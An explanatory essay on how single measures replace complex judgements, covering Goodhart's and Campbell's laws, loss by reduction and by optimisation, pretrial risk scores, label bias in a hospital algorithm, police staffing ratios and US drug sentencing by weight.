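# What happens when one measure replaces a complex judgement

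## Judgements, proxies and targets

Courts, police forces, schools and public agencies make many decisions that require weighing several considerations without a formula. Often they come to rely instead on a single quantity that they can measure or predict, such as the weight of a drug, the share of crimes that the police solve, or the probability that a defendant will be rearrested within a year. Two officials who apply the same number to the same facts reach the same result, and an outsider can check their work. But a single number leaves out some relevant considerations, and once promotions, budgets or a person's liberty depend on it, people look for ways to change it.

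Economists and social scientists described the problem in the 1970s. Two of their formulations, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, are now used far beyond their original fields. Researchers who train AI systems use them because a training method needs a number to raise.

### Releasing a defendant before trial

When federal agents in the United States arrest a man for possessing a gun illegally, a judge has to decide whether he spends the months before his trial at home or in jail. The United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) sets out the procedure. The judge starts from release on the man's promise to return. If that would not reasonably assure that he comes to court and that other people stay safe, the judge must add the least restrictive conditions that would be enough, such as a curfew or regular reporting to an agency. The judge orders jail only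 if no set of conditions would be enough. For some serious charges, the law presumes that none would be, and the defendant has to rebut that presumption.

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant must consider the nature of the charge, the weight of the evidence and the danger that release would pose to anyone. The judge must also consider the defendant's character, health, family ties, job, finances, time living in the area, past conduct, drug and alcohol use, criminal record and record of appearing in court. The statute does not assign weights to any of these factors.

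The harm that detention itself does is less clearly part of the decision. A man who spends three months in jail may well lose his job, and his children go without a parent. The statute lists family ties and employment, but only as evidence of whether he will come back and whether others will be safe, and it does not list the effect jail would have on them. Congress did include a related concern in the Bail Reform Act of 1966, whose purpose clause opposes the needless detention of anyone, rich or poor. The presumption of innocence, which underlies the whole decision, still applies at this stage, as the plain-language summary in PolicyRisk's *Release or Detention of a Defendant Pending Trial* notes.

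A decision of this kind is a *judgement*, in which the judge weighs several considerations in the particular case without a fixed formula. The things the judge cares about, such as the danger to other people, are *constructs*. Nobody can look up a construct in a file, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The number of court dates a defendant has missed can be a proxy for unreliability, and the predicted probability of a new arrest can be a proxy for danger. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) gives examples from other fields, pairing patients' health with the number of patients a hospital treats, and pupils' knowledge with their scores on standardised tests.

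*Reduction* happens when one proxy replaces the whole judgement. For example, a county would reduce the decision about pretrial release if it ordered judges to release everyone whose predicted probability of a new arrest is below 20 per cent and to detain everyone else. A judge who considers that probability along with the defendant's job and children is not reducing the decision. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to it. The 20 per cent rule makes the predicted probability a target because a defendant's release depends on it. A bonus for pretrial staff whose released defendants are not arrested again would also create a target, even if judges kept weighing everything as before.

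### The laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In July 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper on Britain's recent experience at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, identifies the paper as the first to refer to the law. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971. In the paper, reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart found the new system troublesome to run.

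Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how many central banks in the early 1970s set targets for the quantity of money as a step towards controlling inflation. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to pick the one that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes in cash terms), and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could account for some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. So Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

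He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation. Economists had a related but more rigorous argument in the Lucas critique. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy changes how people behave, so relationships in past data are a poor guide to the new policy's effects. Goodhart accepts that his law contains the core of that argument, but he thinks it is also more general. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct, or ignore manipulation they notice, to claim success. Police forces and court systems face the same temptation wherever the public judges officials by a figure those officials chose.

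The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about the audit of British universities, whose teaching, research and administration faced growing national scrutiny, and she took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting who had restated Goodhart's remark a year earlier. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it makes a different and stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that a relationship between two quantities, money and income, tends to fail under pressure, while Strathern wrote without qualification that the measure itself stops being good. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, observe that people have interpreted the law more widely than its original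 wording. Goodhart's weaker claim is safer, since a target can keep carrying some information for a long time. In Braganza's computer simulations, competition for a proxy usually led to a fairly stable level of corruption, which depended partly on how much people cared about doing the job well.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. In a 1976 paper he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the processes it is meant to monitor. He was claiming both that the figure becomes less accurate and that the activity it measures gets worse.

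One of Campbell's examples compares vote counts and census figures from Chicago. Vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people in the region trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Another example comes from an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the test. Most people were scandalised when this came out, although the contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what children had learned under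 ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value when the score became the aim. He drew further cases from police statistics, and he admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope that their professors will teach well but promote them for their research. Kerr gave several reasons why organisations do this, including a fascination with "objective" criteria and a tendency to reward whatever is most visible. The problem can arise even when the measure is accurate. A professor's publication list may be an accurate record of research, but the university also wanted good teaching.

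Kerr called it a folly to reward one thing while hoping for another. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argued that large organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do it. One of their examples is a police department, whose working goals may require practical activities like "social work". If they are right, a gap between what an organisation rewards and what it hopes for does not prove a mistake, and one has to find out what happened to the unrewarded goal before calling it one.

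### Loss by reduction and loss by optimisation

People often cite these laws for two kinds of damage that have different causes. Some notation makes it easier to keep them apart. Let V be the true value of a decision, everything considered. V depends on several elements:

V = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In the release decision, x₁ might be the safety of other people, x₂ the defendant's return to court, x₃ the survival of his job and family life, and so on. The proxy M records only one of these elements, and usually with some error e:

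M = x₁ + e

Suppose two defendants under the county's 20 per cent rule each have a predicted probability of 25 per cent. One is the only carer of two small children and has worked for the same firm for nine years. The other has no job and no dependants. A judge might well have released the first under a curfew, because detention would do much more harm in that case, but both have the same M, so both go to jail under the rule. This is *loss by reduction*. It comes from ignoring x₂ to xₙ, and it would occur even if nobody responded to the measure.

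The size of the loss depends on what the proxy omits. If the other elements differ little from case to case, or mostly rise and fall with x₁, M ranks the cases in nearly the same order as V and the loss is small. Braganza points out that the parts of a goal that are easiest to quantify are the most likely to end up in the proxy, so the damage falls mostly on the parts that are hard to quantify, where evidence of the damage also tends to be qualitative.

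*Loss by optimisation* begins when somebody tries to improve M. Suppose the county judges its pretrial agency by the share of released defendants whom the police arrest again. The agency has been recommending release for 100 people a month, 10 of whom are arrested again. It now recommends jail for the 30 with the highest predicted risk, and the judges agree. Six of those 30 would have been arrested again, so the agency is left with 4 arrests among 70 people, and its rate falls from 10 per cent to about 5.7 per cent. The other 24 people in jail would not have been arrested. The agency could lower its rate further by recommending release for almost nobody. Whether V has risen depends on whether preventing one arrest is worth detaining five people, which the arrest rate does not measure.

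The total loss is the sum of the loss by reduction and the loss by optimisation. Of the available options, A has the highest V and B has the highest M. The loss by reduction is V(A) − V(B), which cannot be negative. Then people learn what counts towards M and act on it, and the option with the highest M becomes B′. The loss by optimisation is V(B) − V(B′), so the total is V(A) − V(B′).

Unlike the first loss, the second can be negative, which makes it a gain. An agency that reminds defendants of their court dates to improve its attendance figures does some good. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem as overusing a metric that can improve a system, to the point where further optimisation is useless or harmful. Braganza pictures the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. When the angle is small, people who work only for the proxy still do the goal some good.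 At 90 degrees their work does nothing for the goal, and at wider angles it does harm.

The size of this loss also depends on who can move M and how hard they try. A defendant cannot change the age at which a court first convicted him, so he can do little to change a score built on that fact. A police officer can change an arrest count more easily, because he decides every day whether to make an arrest. The loss can occur without cheating. People may shift their time towards whatever is measured, and a computer that searches through very many options will tend to pick those where the error e happens to be high. The term *optimisation pressure* covers both how hard someone searches for a higher M and how many options they search over.

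Decision A is an ideal that no court reaches every time. A fair test compares a measured rule with the decisions officials were making before it, which can be poor. Bail is supposed to bring the accused back to court. Yet in the mid-1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), Congress believed that an accused person's chance of release depended mainly on wealth, even though judges were free to weigh everything. (A federal judge today may not impose a financial condition that results in the defendant's detention.) So a rule can be much worse than Decision A and still better than the judgement it replaced.

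The cases that follow show one loss or the other, and several show both. Timing helps to tell them apart. Loss by reduction begins as soon as the measure is adopted, and a researcher can look for it by applying the rule to cases that officials decided before the rule existed. Loss by optimisation appears only after people have learned that the measure counts. The measure itself is a poor way to detect this loss, because M goes up. Braganza suggests looking at quantities that play little part in the competition, since people have had little reason to distort them. For the pretrial agency, one such quantity could be the number of people in jail whose cases end without a conviction.

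## Choosing the one outcome that stands for a judgement

A rule such as the county's 20 per cent cut-off needs a predicted probability for every defendant. To produce one, a developer has to turn a legal question into something a computer can learn from records, a task data scientists call problem formulation. The developer makes several choices in doing this, and each drops part of the original question.

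### From a legal question to a cut-off

Under the federal test for release, a judge has to consider what conditions such as a curfew or regular reporting would achieve for a particular defendant. A developer takes flight and danger from this test but leaves out the conditions, and so treats flight and danger as traits the defendant already has.

The developer uses missed hearings, which court clerks record, in place of flight, and new arrests, which police record, in place of danger. A defendant may miss a hearing because he fled abroad or because his bus broke down. A new arrest may be for shoplifting or for a shooting, and it may be a mistake, while an assault that nobody reports usually leads to no arrest.

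The developer then defines the *label*, the recorded outcome that the system will learn to predict. The label for danger might be 1 if the county's police arrest the defendant on any charge within a year of release, and 0 if they do not. An arrest in another county does not count, and six arrests count the same as one. Defendants whom judges kept in jail have no label, because they had no chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime outside. The system therefore learns only from defendants whom judges released.

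A computer uses the labels and files of past defendants to calculate a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a person is to have the label in future. If the files contain only age and number of past arrests, people who match on both get the same score, even if a judge would have noticed other differences between them.

The cut-off comes last. Under the 20 per cent rule, defendants who score 21 per cent and 80 per cent both go to jail, while one who scores 19 per cent goes home. At a score of exactly 20 per cent, the county jails about five people to prevent one arrest, and data cannot show whether that trade-off is right.

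### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-documented example of a badly chosen label comes from medicine. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find suitable patients. The 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product. Outside researchers can rarely see how such software works, but this team had its inputs, its label, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

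The hospitals wanted to reach the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients who most needed care. The manufacturer used each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label for need. Most of the industry did the same, and the choice was reasonable, since sick people generally cost more and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The software did not use race.

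The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score, and laboratory tests showed worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

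The researchers simulated a correction to see how this had affected selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation did not bring in sick white patients from below the cut-off, so the 46.5 per cent figure shows how large the gap was there but does not predict what a better score would produce.

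Yet the software predicted cost well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a doctor or to get away from work and children, that many Black patients distrust the health system, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently. Patients who received less care cost less, so the software gave them lower scores.

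The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
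| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, and a hospital could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients in the group nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom.

When the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

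### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) used examples from health care to argue that algorithms trained to predict a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this source of bias is harder to detect than others. When a commercial product underestimates how ill some patients are, it repeats the error in every hospital that buys it, rather than in one doctor's practice.

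*Label bias* is error that arises because the label differs systematically from the construct. In the earlier notation, M = x₁ + e, random errors in e tend to cancel out over many people, but under label bias e is consistently higher for some people than for others. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) offers a formal criterion that can be applied to arrests. Arrest is an unbiased proxy for offending across two groups only if the police are equally likely to arrest people from either group who commit the same offences. If they are more likely to arrest people from one group, a developer who checks the predictions against arrests will miss the bias, because the arrests contain the same error. A developer who tries to make the scores fairer by building a separate model for each group, so that each predicts arrests as well as possible, may make them less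 fair as predictions of offending.

A second record that does not share the error can expose it. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests. These were imperfect too, because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. The Black patients were sicker than the white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, so the count of conditions probably understated the gap in their health. Courts have no comparable record of offending, since many crimes never reach the police.

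There is good reason to think that arrests are biased in this way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how fast people drove, and found that the number of speeding tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after accounting for speed. When police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, they can also reinforce the bias by making more arrests in the areas where they made more before.

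Their own result is that, under label bias, putting more information into a score can make its predictions of the construct worse. Many developers put in everything they have because they expect useful information to improve the predictions and useless information to do no harm. This is generally true for predictions of the label.

Take 200 released defendants of the same age, each with one past arrest. Half live in a district that the police patrol heavily, and half in a district that they patrol lightly. Someone in the lightly policed district can commit several offences before the police catch him once, so a single past arrest there suggests more offending than it does in the other district. Suppose that the following year turns out like this:

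| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who offend | 40% | 50% |
| Defendants whom the police arrest | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted risk, ignoring district | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted risk, using district | 30% | 20% |

The model that uses the district matches the arrests exactly, while the model without it is off by 5 points in both places. But the model without the district predicts actual offending better, as measured by mean squared error. Its errors are 15 and 25 points, and their squares average 425, while the other model's errors are 10 and 30 points, and their squares average 500. If the county had room to jail only half of these defendants and used the model with the district to choose them, it would jail everyone from the heavily policed district, 40 of whom would have offended. Choosing at random would catch 45 on average.

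Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. If, among people who are alike in everything else the model uses, a feature goes with more arrests but less offending, or with fewer arrests but more offending, a developer should normally leave it out. A feature can still be worth including when it has a real link to offending. If 50 per cent of defendants in the heavily policed district and 40 per cent in the other had offended, with the same arrests as before, the average squared error would have been 400 with the district in the model and 425 without it. More information also generally helps when the label differs from the construct only by random noise.

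A developer can check how a district relates to arrests but not how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the same problem. They had data on 25,918 felony arrests in one large American county, including later rearrests, but had to simulate later offending under various assumptions. The theorem is sound, but nobody knows how many of the scores courts use meet its condition.

### The case against predictive optimization

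Some researchers think that problems of this kind count against predictive optimization as a whole. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines the practice as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Pretrial risk scores fit this definition. A program that applies existing eligibility rules for welfare does not, because it makes no predictions. Software that forecasts where crime will happen does not fit either, because it does not make decisions about individuals.

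In one thought experiment, an American state abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must pass a driving test and also have a low predicted risk of an accident in the coming year. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenage drivers, even with 10 per cent more of them on the road. But accidents are rare, so the developers train the model partly on speeding violations, and they have no data on drivers under 16. Wealth and neighbourhood are good predictors, so some families move house to improve a child's score. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail cannot find out why, which makes an appeal almost useless.

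Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to real systems, including the mismatch between label and construct and the possibility that a good prediction will not lead to a good decision. Supporters of prediction compare some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. Pretrial release is different, because a judge who knows that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing still does not know whether jail, a reminder or a lift to court would work best. The hospital programme had the same weakness, because extra nursing does not always help the sickest patients most.

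The other objections are that the people a system is used on often differ from those in its training data, that nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, that technical adjustments cannot repair unequal performance between groups, that proper appeals use up much of the money the system was supposed to save, and that people change their behaviour in response, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. They add that their critique applies less strongly when a person treats the score as one factor among several.

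Defenders of using a single outcome reply that the alternatives have similar faults, which are harder to see. Wang and colleagues make much of this case themselves. Officials who write rules for a welfare programme often start from a vague aim such as helping the "deserving", pick a few categories that seem relevant, and never test whether the rules achieve the aim. An official who decides case by case does not have to state an aim at all, and may be inconsistent or biased. A judge who guesses from a defendant's clothes and manner whether he will return to court is also using a proxy, but because it isn't written down, nobody can compare it with what happened afterwards. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error in the health software because its label was explicit.

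Their study also gives some evidence on how well people correct a poor score. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection within each band of the score would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. So the doctors corrected little or none of the bias. But they were working from the software's shortlist, and administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not show whom they would have chosen on their own.

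Wang and colleagues doubt that redesigning a system can easily overcome their objections, while Obermeyer and colleagues write that "label biases are fixable". The hospital result supports the second view where a better record already exists. It gives much less reason to expect a fix for arrest data, because courts have no record of the offences that police missed. Even in the hospital, the new label did not show which patients the programme would help. The case for making developers prove their systems safe is therefore stronger in criminal justice than in medicine, although the officials whom a system would replace have seldom had to meet a similar requirement.

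### Police per homicide and police per head

The choice of measure can decide a result even when no prediction is involved. Mahajan (2026), in *Why Criminal Justice Data Doesn’t Always Yield Answers*, gives the example of two towns. In the first, one ambulance takes 5 minutes to arrive and another takes 15, while in the second, ambulances always take 10. Both towns average 10 minutes, but the first does worse if one counts arrivals that take more than 10 minutes.

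Mahajan was writing about a dispute over American policing. In a book published in September 2026, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that the United States should hire more police officers, partly because this would reduce killings by police. He relied on *The Injustice of Underpolicing in America* (Lewis and Usmani, 2022). The United States has about 212 officers per 100,000 residents, which is unremarkable for a rich country. Lewis and Usmani preferred to divide the number of officers by the number of homicides, to measure the size of the police force relative to serious crime. On that measure, the United States has about one-ninth as many officers as the median developed country. They also found that countries with more officers per homicide tended to have fewer killings by police.

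Homicide is itself a proxy here, chosen for two reasons. Countries define assault and sexual violence so differently that their figures are hard to compare. Homicide also accounts for about 70 per cent of the total cost of crime, as estimated from what people would pay to avoid becoming victims.

In November 2026, Brenden Beck, a criminal justice professor at Rutgers University, reanalysed their data with the usual measure, officers per head of population. As Mahajan reports, the link with police killings disappeared. Beck thinks that the original result mostly reflected how violent the countries were. The arithmetic shows how this could happen:

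officers per homicide = officers per head ÷ homicides per head

Imagine two countries that each have 200 police officers per 100,000 people. One has 1 homicide per 100,000 and the other has 5, so they have 200 and 40 officers per homicide. If police kill more people in violent countries, for instance because they meet more armed suspects, the country with 40 officers per homicide will have more killings by police, even though both countries have the same number of officers per person.

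Barry Latzer, a retired professor of criminal justice, had made a similar point in the Academy of Criminal Justice Sciences' *Police Forum* (2022). He argued that the American ratio is low mainly because there are so many homicides. In 2015, New York had 352 and London, a slightly larger city, had 109. He also objected to national averages, since most American police departments serve small towns with little violence. The twenty American cities he listed as having the highest homicide rates averaged 328 officers per 100,000 people, close to the European Union's 337. But this compares violent American cities with whole European countries, including their villages, which makes the American figure look better than it should. In *Gladwell's American Way of Killing, Reviewed* (2026), Latzer later wrote that Gladwell's main proposal rests on research errors.

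Lewis and Usmani warned that their correlation did not prove a cause, and that another factor, such as inequality, might raise both homicides and police killings. Their ratio of officers to homicides is a sensible way to describe how stretched a police force is, which officers per head cannot show. But it does not reliably show what hiring would do, because hiring directly changes only the number of officers, while the countries compared also differ greatly in their number of homicides. Beck's result does not prove that hiring has no effect either. Violent countries may hire more police in response to the violence, which could hide a benefit of hiring when countries are compared by officers per head.

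## Sentencing by the weight of the drug

A judgement can be reduced to one quantity without software. Since 1987, federal judges in the United States have begun most drug sentences by looking up the drug's weight in a table. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, courts sentenced 15,950 people under the drug trafficking guideline in fiscal 2025, nearly a quarter of all federal cases.

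A sentencing judge has to consider how serious the offence was, what will deter others, what will protect the public, and what training or treatment the defendant needs. Most arguments about drug sentences focus on culpability, or how much blame a person deserves. The weight of the drug is a proxy for culpability, and defenders of sentencing by weight also use it as a proxy for harm.

### From weight to months

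The Drug Quantity Table turns the type and weight of a drug into a *base offence level*, which runs from 6 to 38. For fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, 40 grams gives level 24, 400 grams level 30, 4 kilograms level 34 and 36 kilograms level 38. Reaching level 38 takes 90 kilograms of heroin or 450 kilograms of cocaine, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Drugs Minus Two* (2014). For most drugs, these weights include any powder a dealer has mixed in.

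The judge then adds levels for factors like violence or leading other people, and subtracts them for a minor role or a guilty plea. A second table combines the final level with the defendant's criminal record to give a range of months. For someone with little or no record, level 24 means 51 to 63 months and level 34 means 151 to 188.

Since the Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Booker in 2005, these ranges have been advisory. A judge must calculate the range but may choose a sentence outside it, so the guideline only partly replaces the judge's own judgement. Congress's mandatory minimum sentences are stricter. Forty grams of fentanyl carries at least five years in prison and 400 grams at least ten, however small the defendant's role, unless an exception applies.

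Congress introduced these weight-based minimums in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. It intended the ten-year minimum for major dealers and the five-year minimum for serious traffickers below them, assuming that people closer to the source of a drug handle larger amounts. *Statement of Jelani Jefferson Exum* (2025), a law professor's testimony to the Commission, says that Congress held no committee hearings on the Act and chose the weights without examining whether they would reflect how much each person was to blame. The Commission then built its table around those weights, although it had meant to base its guidelines on data.

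### A courier and an organiser with the same load

Suppose police stop a lorry carrying 40 kilograms of powder that contains fentanyl. The driver is making a single trip for a fixed fee. His passenger arranged the shipment and runs a group of six people. Both have almost no criminal record and plead guilty.

| | Driver | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Base level from the weight | 38 | 38 |
| After the cap for minor roles | 30 | 38 |
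| After the role adjustment | 26 | 42 |
| After the guilty plea | 23 | 39 |
| Range in months | 46–57 | 262–327 |

If the judge made no finding about role, both men would end at level 35, with a range of 168 to 210 months. A finding that the driver was only a courier therefore takes about ten years off his range.

The cap in the second row dates from 2002, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 833* lowered it from 1 November 2025. The base level is now at most 32 for anyone who receives a reduction for a minor role, and at most 30 for anyone who receives the full four-level reduction. Under the amendment, four levels are generally right for people whose main function was plainly among the lowest in the trade, such as couriers, lookouts and people who run errands. Two levels are generally right for other low-level work, such as selling small amounts for little or no money.

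Previously, judges could refuse a courier the reduction because the courier was no less culpable than the other people in the case, who might all have been couriers. The new instruction no longer allows that reason. The Commission had tried to encourage wider use of the reduction in 2015, without lasting effect. It found that judges rarely took off more than two levels. Under the old rules, a two-level reduction would have left the driver with a range of 87 to 108 months.

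For a courier who receives the full reduction, weight above 400 grams no longer matters. He gets a base level of 30 and the same final range whether he carries 400 grams or 40 kilograms. Weight still matters for the organiser, whose range would be 108 to 135 months for 400 grams and 262 to 327 months for 40 kilograms.

The ten-year minimum can still override the driver's guideline range. To avoid it, he would usually have to help prosecutors or qualify for the *safety valve*, an exception for people with limited criminal records who did not lead others and who truthfully tell the government what they know. The safety valve does not depend on weight, and it would take another two levels off his guideline calculation.

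### How well weight tracks rank

In fiscal 2023, judges used the table to sentence 18,218 people, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Drug Offenses*. Of these, 64.5 per cent had base levels between 30 and 38, and 2,562 people were at level 38, the top level. Weight seems to be a poor sign of rank, because judges gave 39.8 per cent of the people at level 38 a reduction for a minor role, compared with 11.4 per cent of those at level 24. The rate for all drug trafficking cases was about 19 per cent, according to the Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief*.

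This pattern may partly reflect what lawyers choose to argue about. At level 32 and above, defendants had more to gain by asking for the reduction because it also triggered the cap. But the Commission's research on methamphetamine cases from fiscal 2022 is also consistent with the pattern. Exum notes that couriers in those cases had more drug weight than people in any other function, even though the guideline treats couriers as among the least culpable.

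Judges do not always reduce a courier's sentence to reflect the courier's role. They did so for 51.4 per cent of couriers in a sample of fentanyl cases from fiscal 2019, and for 76.7 per cent in a sample of methamphetamine cases from fiscal 2022. Some couriers who received no reduction may have done more than carry drugs, since a courier who makes dozens of trips may know the business well.

Weight seems to have little effect on sentences at the top of the table. In fiscal 2023, the average guideline minimum was 144 months at level 34 and 172 months at level 38, but the average sentence rose only from 101 months to 105. The sentence averages include cases in which judges gave a lower sentence because the defendant had helped prosecutors or joined a programme for early guilty pleas. These made up 43.4 per cent of cases at level 38. The small increase therefore reflects bargains with prosecutors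 as well as judges' opinions of the guideline.

### Role and quantity on two axes

Judges in England and Wales also sentence drug dealers partly by weight, but they consider it together with the defendant's role. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline for supplying drugs, the judge decides whether the defendant had a leading, significant or lesser role, and places the offence in one of four categories of harm that depend mainly on quantity. A grid gives a starting point and a range of sentences for each combination. For cocaine, the top category is based on 5 kilograms and the third on 150 grams.

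The two systems can rank the same people in opposite order. The table below compares a courier who carries 5 kilograms of cocaine with an organiser whose group sells 150 grams. It leaves out guilty pleas and assumes that the American courier gets the full four-level reduction.

| | England and Wales, starting point | United States, guideline range |
|---|---|---|
| Courier, lesser role, 5 kg | 7 years | 63–78 months |
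| Organiser, leading role, 150 g | 8 years 6 months | 33–41 months |

In England the organiser starts with the longer sentence. In the United States the courier's sentencing range is about twice the organiser's, because the difference in weight between the two loads is worth 14 offence levels, while adjustments for role move a defendant up or down by at most four. A ten-year minimum also applies to 5 kilograms of cocaine unless the courier qualifies for an exception.

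The English design was partly a reaction to the American one. *Did the Sentencing Commission Just Make the Guidelines Even Worse?*, an essay by a veteran of federal sentencing policy, recalls a 2005 visit to the council that then wrote the English guidelines. The council's staff director said everyone working on the reform had agreed to avoid the structure of the federal manual. He objected to its complicated formulas, its false precision, and its reliance on quantifiable factors that mostly added up harm.

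English judges consider an offender's role as well as the quantity of the drug. Quantity is still a proxy, because it sets the category of harm, and a judge can be wrong about someone's role. But judges have to decide role in every case of this kind, which shows that courts can make such findings routinely.

### The proposal to sentence by function

In January 2025 the Commission proposed larger changes than it later adopted. One would have lowered the table's highest level from 38 to 34, 32 or 30. Another would have replaced the general adjustment for role with a new reduction for low-level drug defendants, based on their function in the trade. Exum supported a ceiling of 30 and a six-level reduction for low-level functions, because function better reflects what a person deserves. The Sentencing Project (2026), a group that campaigns for less imprisonment, later argued that low-level participants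 can be held liable for amounts that do not reflect their role, intentions or power.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) opposed both proposals. It argued that a ceiling would treat 4 kilograms of fentanyl like 400 and would help cartel leaders most. In its example, the recommended sentence for a violent leader with more than 36 kilograms would fall from life to as little as 14 years under the lowest ceiling. It also thought shorter sentences would give major traffickers less reason to help investigators.

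The Department objected to sentencing by function mainly because the relevant facts are hard to prove. Prosecutors often have no evidence of who owned the drugs or took the profits, especially when the traffickers used encrypted messages. The only evidence that a defendant acted out of fear or family loyalty may be the defendant's own account. The Department also pointed out that a courier might drive a small load across the border once for $500 or regularly move hundreds of kilograms across the country by lorry. A rule that classes both couriers as low-level uses a crude proxy, as sentencing by weight does.

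The final amendment meets part of this objection. It leaves the table unchanged for defendants without a minor role, and it lets the judge decide the size of the reduction after considering all the circumstances. But it relies on a defendant's "primary function", so some of the disputes the Department predicted are likely. Defendants already appeal findings about their role. In October 2026, Law360's *1st Circ. Orders New Look At Defendant's Role In Drug Org* reported that a federal appeals court had ordered a new sentence for a Boston man because the judge had wrongly found that he was not a low-level player.

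The best argument for weight is that it is more consistent than judgements of blame. A laboratory can weigh a package, and the defence can have it weighed again. Two people caught with the same amount of the same drug start at the same offence level in Maine and in Texas, whoever the judge is. In contrast, the Commission found that districts differed in how they applied the reduction for minor roles, and Exum, though a critic of the table, accepts that racial bias can affect assessments of blame at every stage of a case. An official who objects that weight ignores the person still has to show that judges would assess the person fairly.

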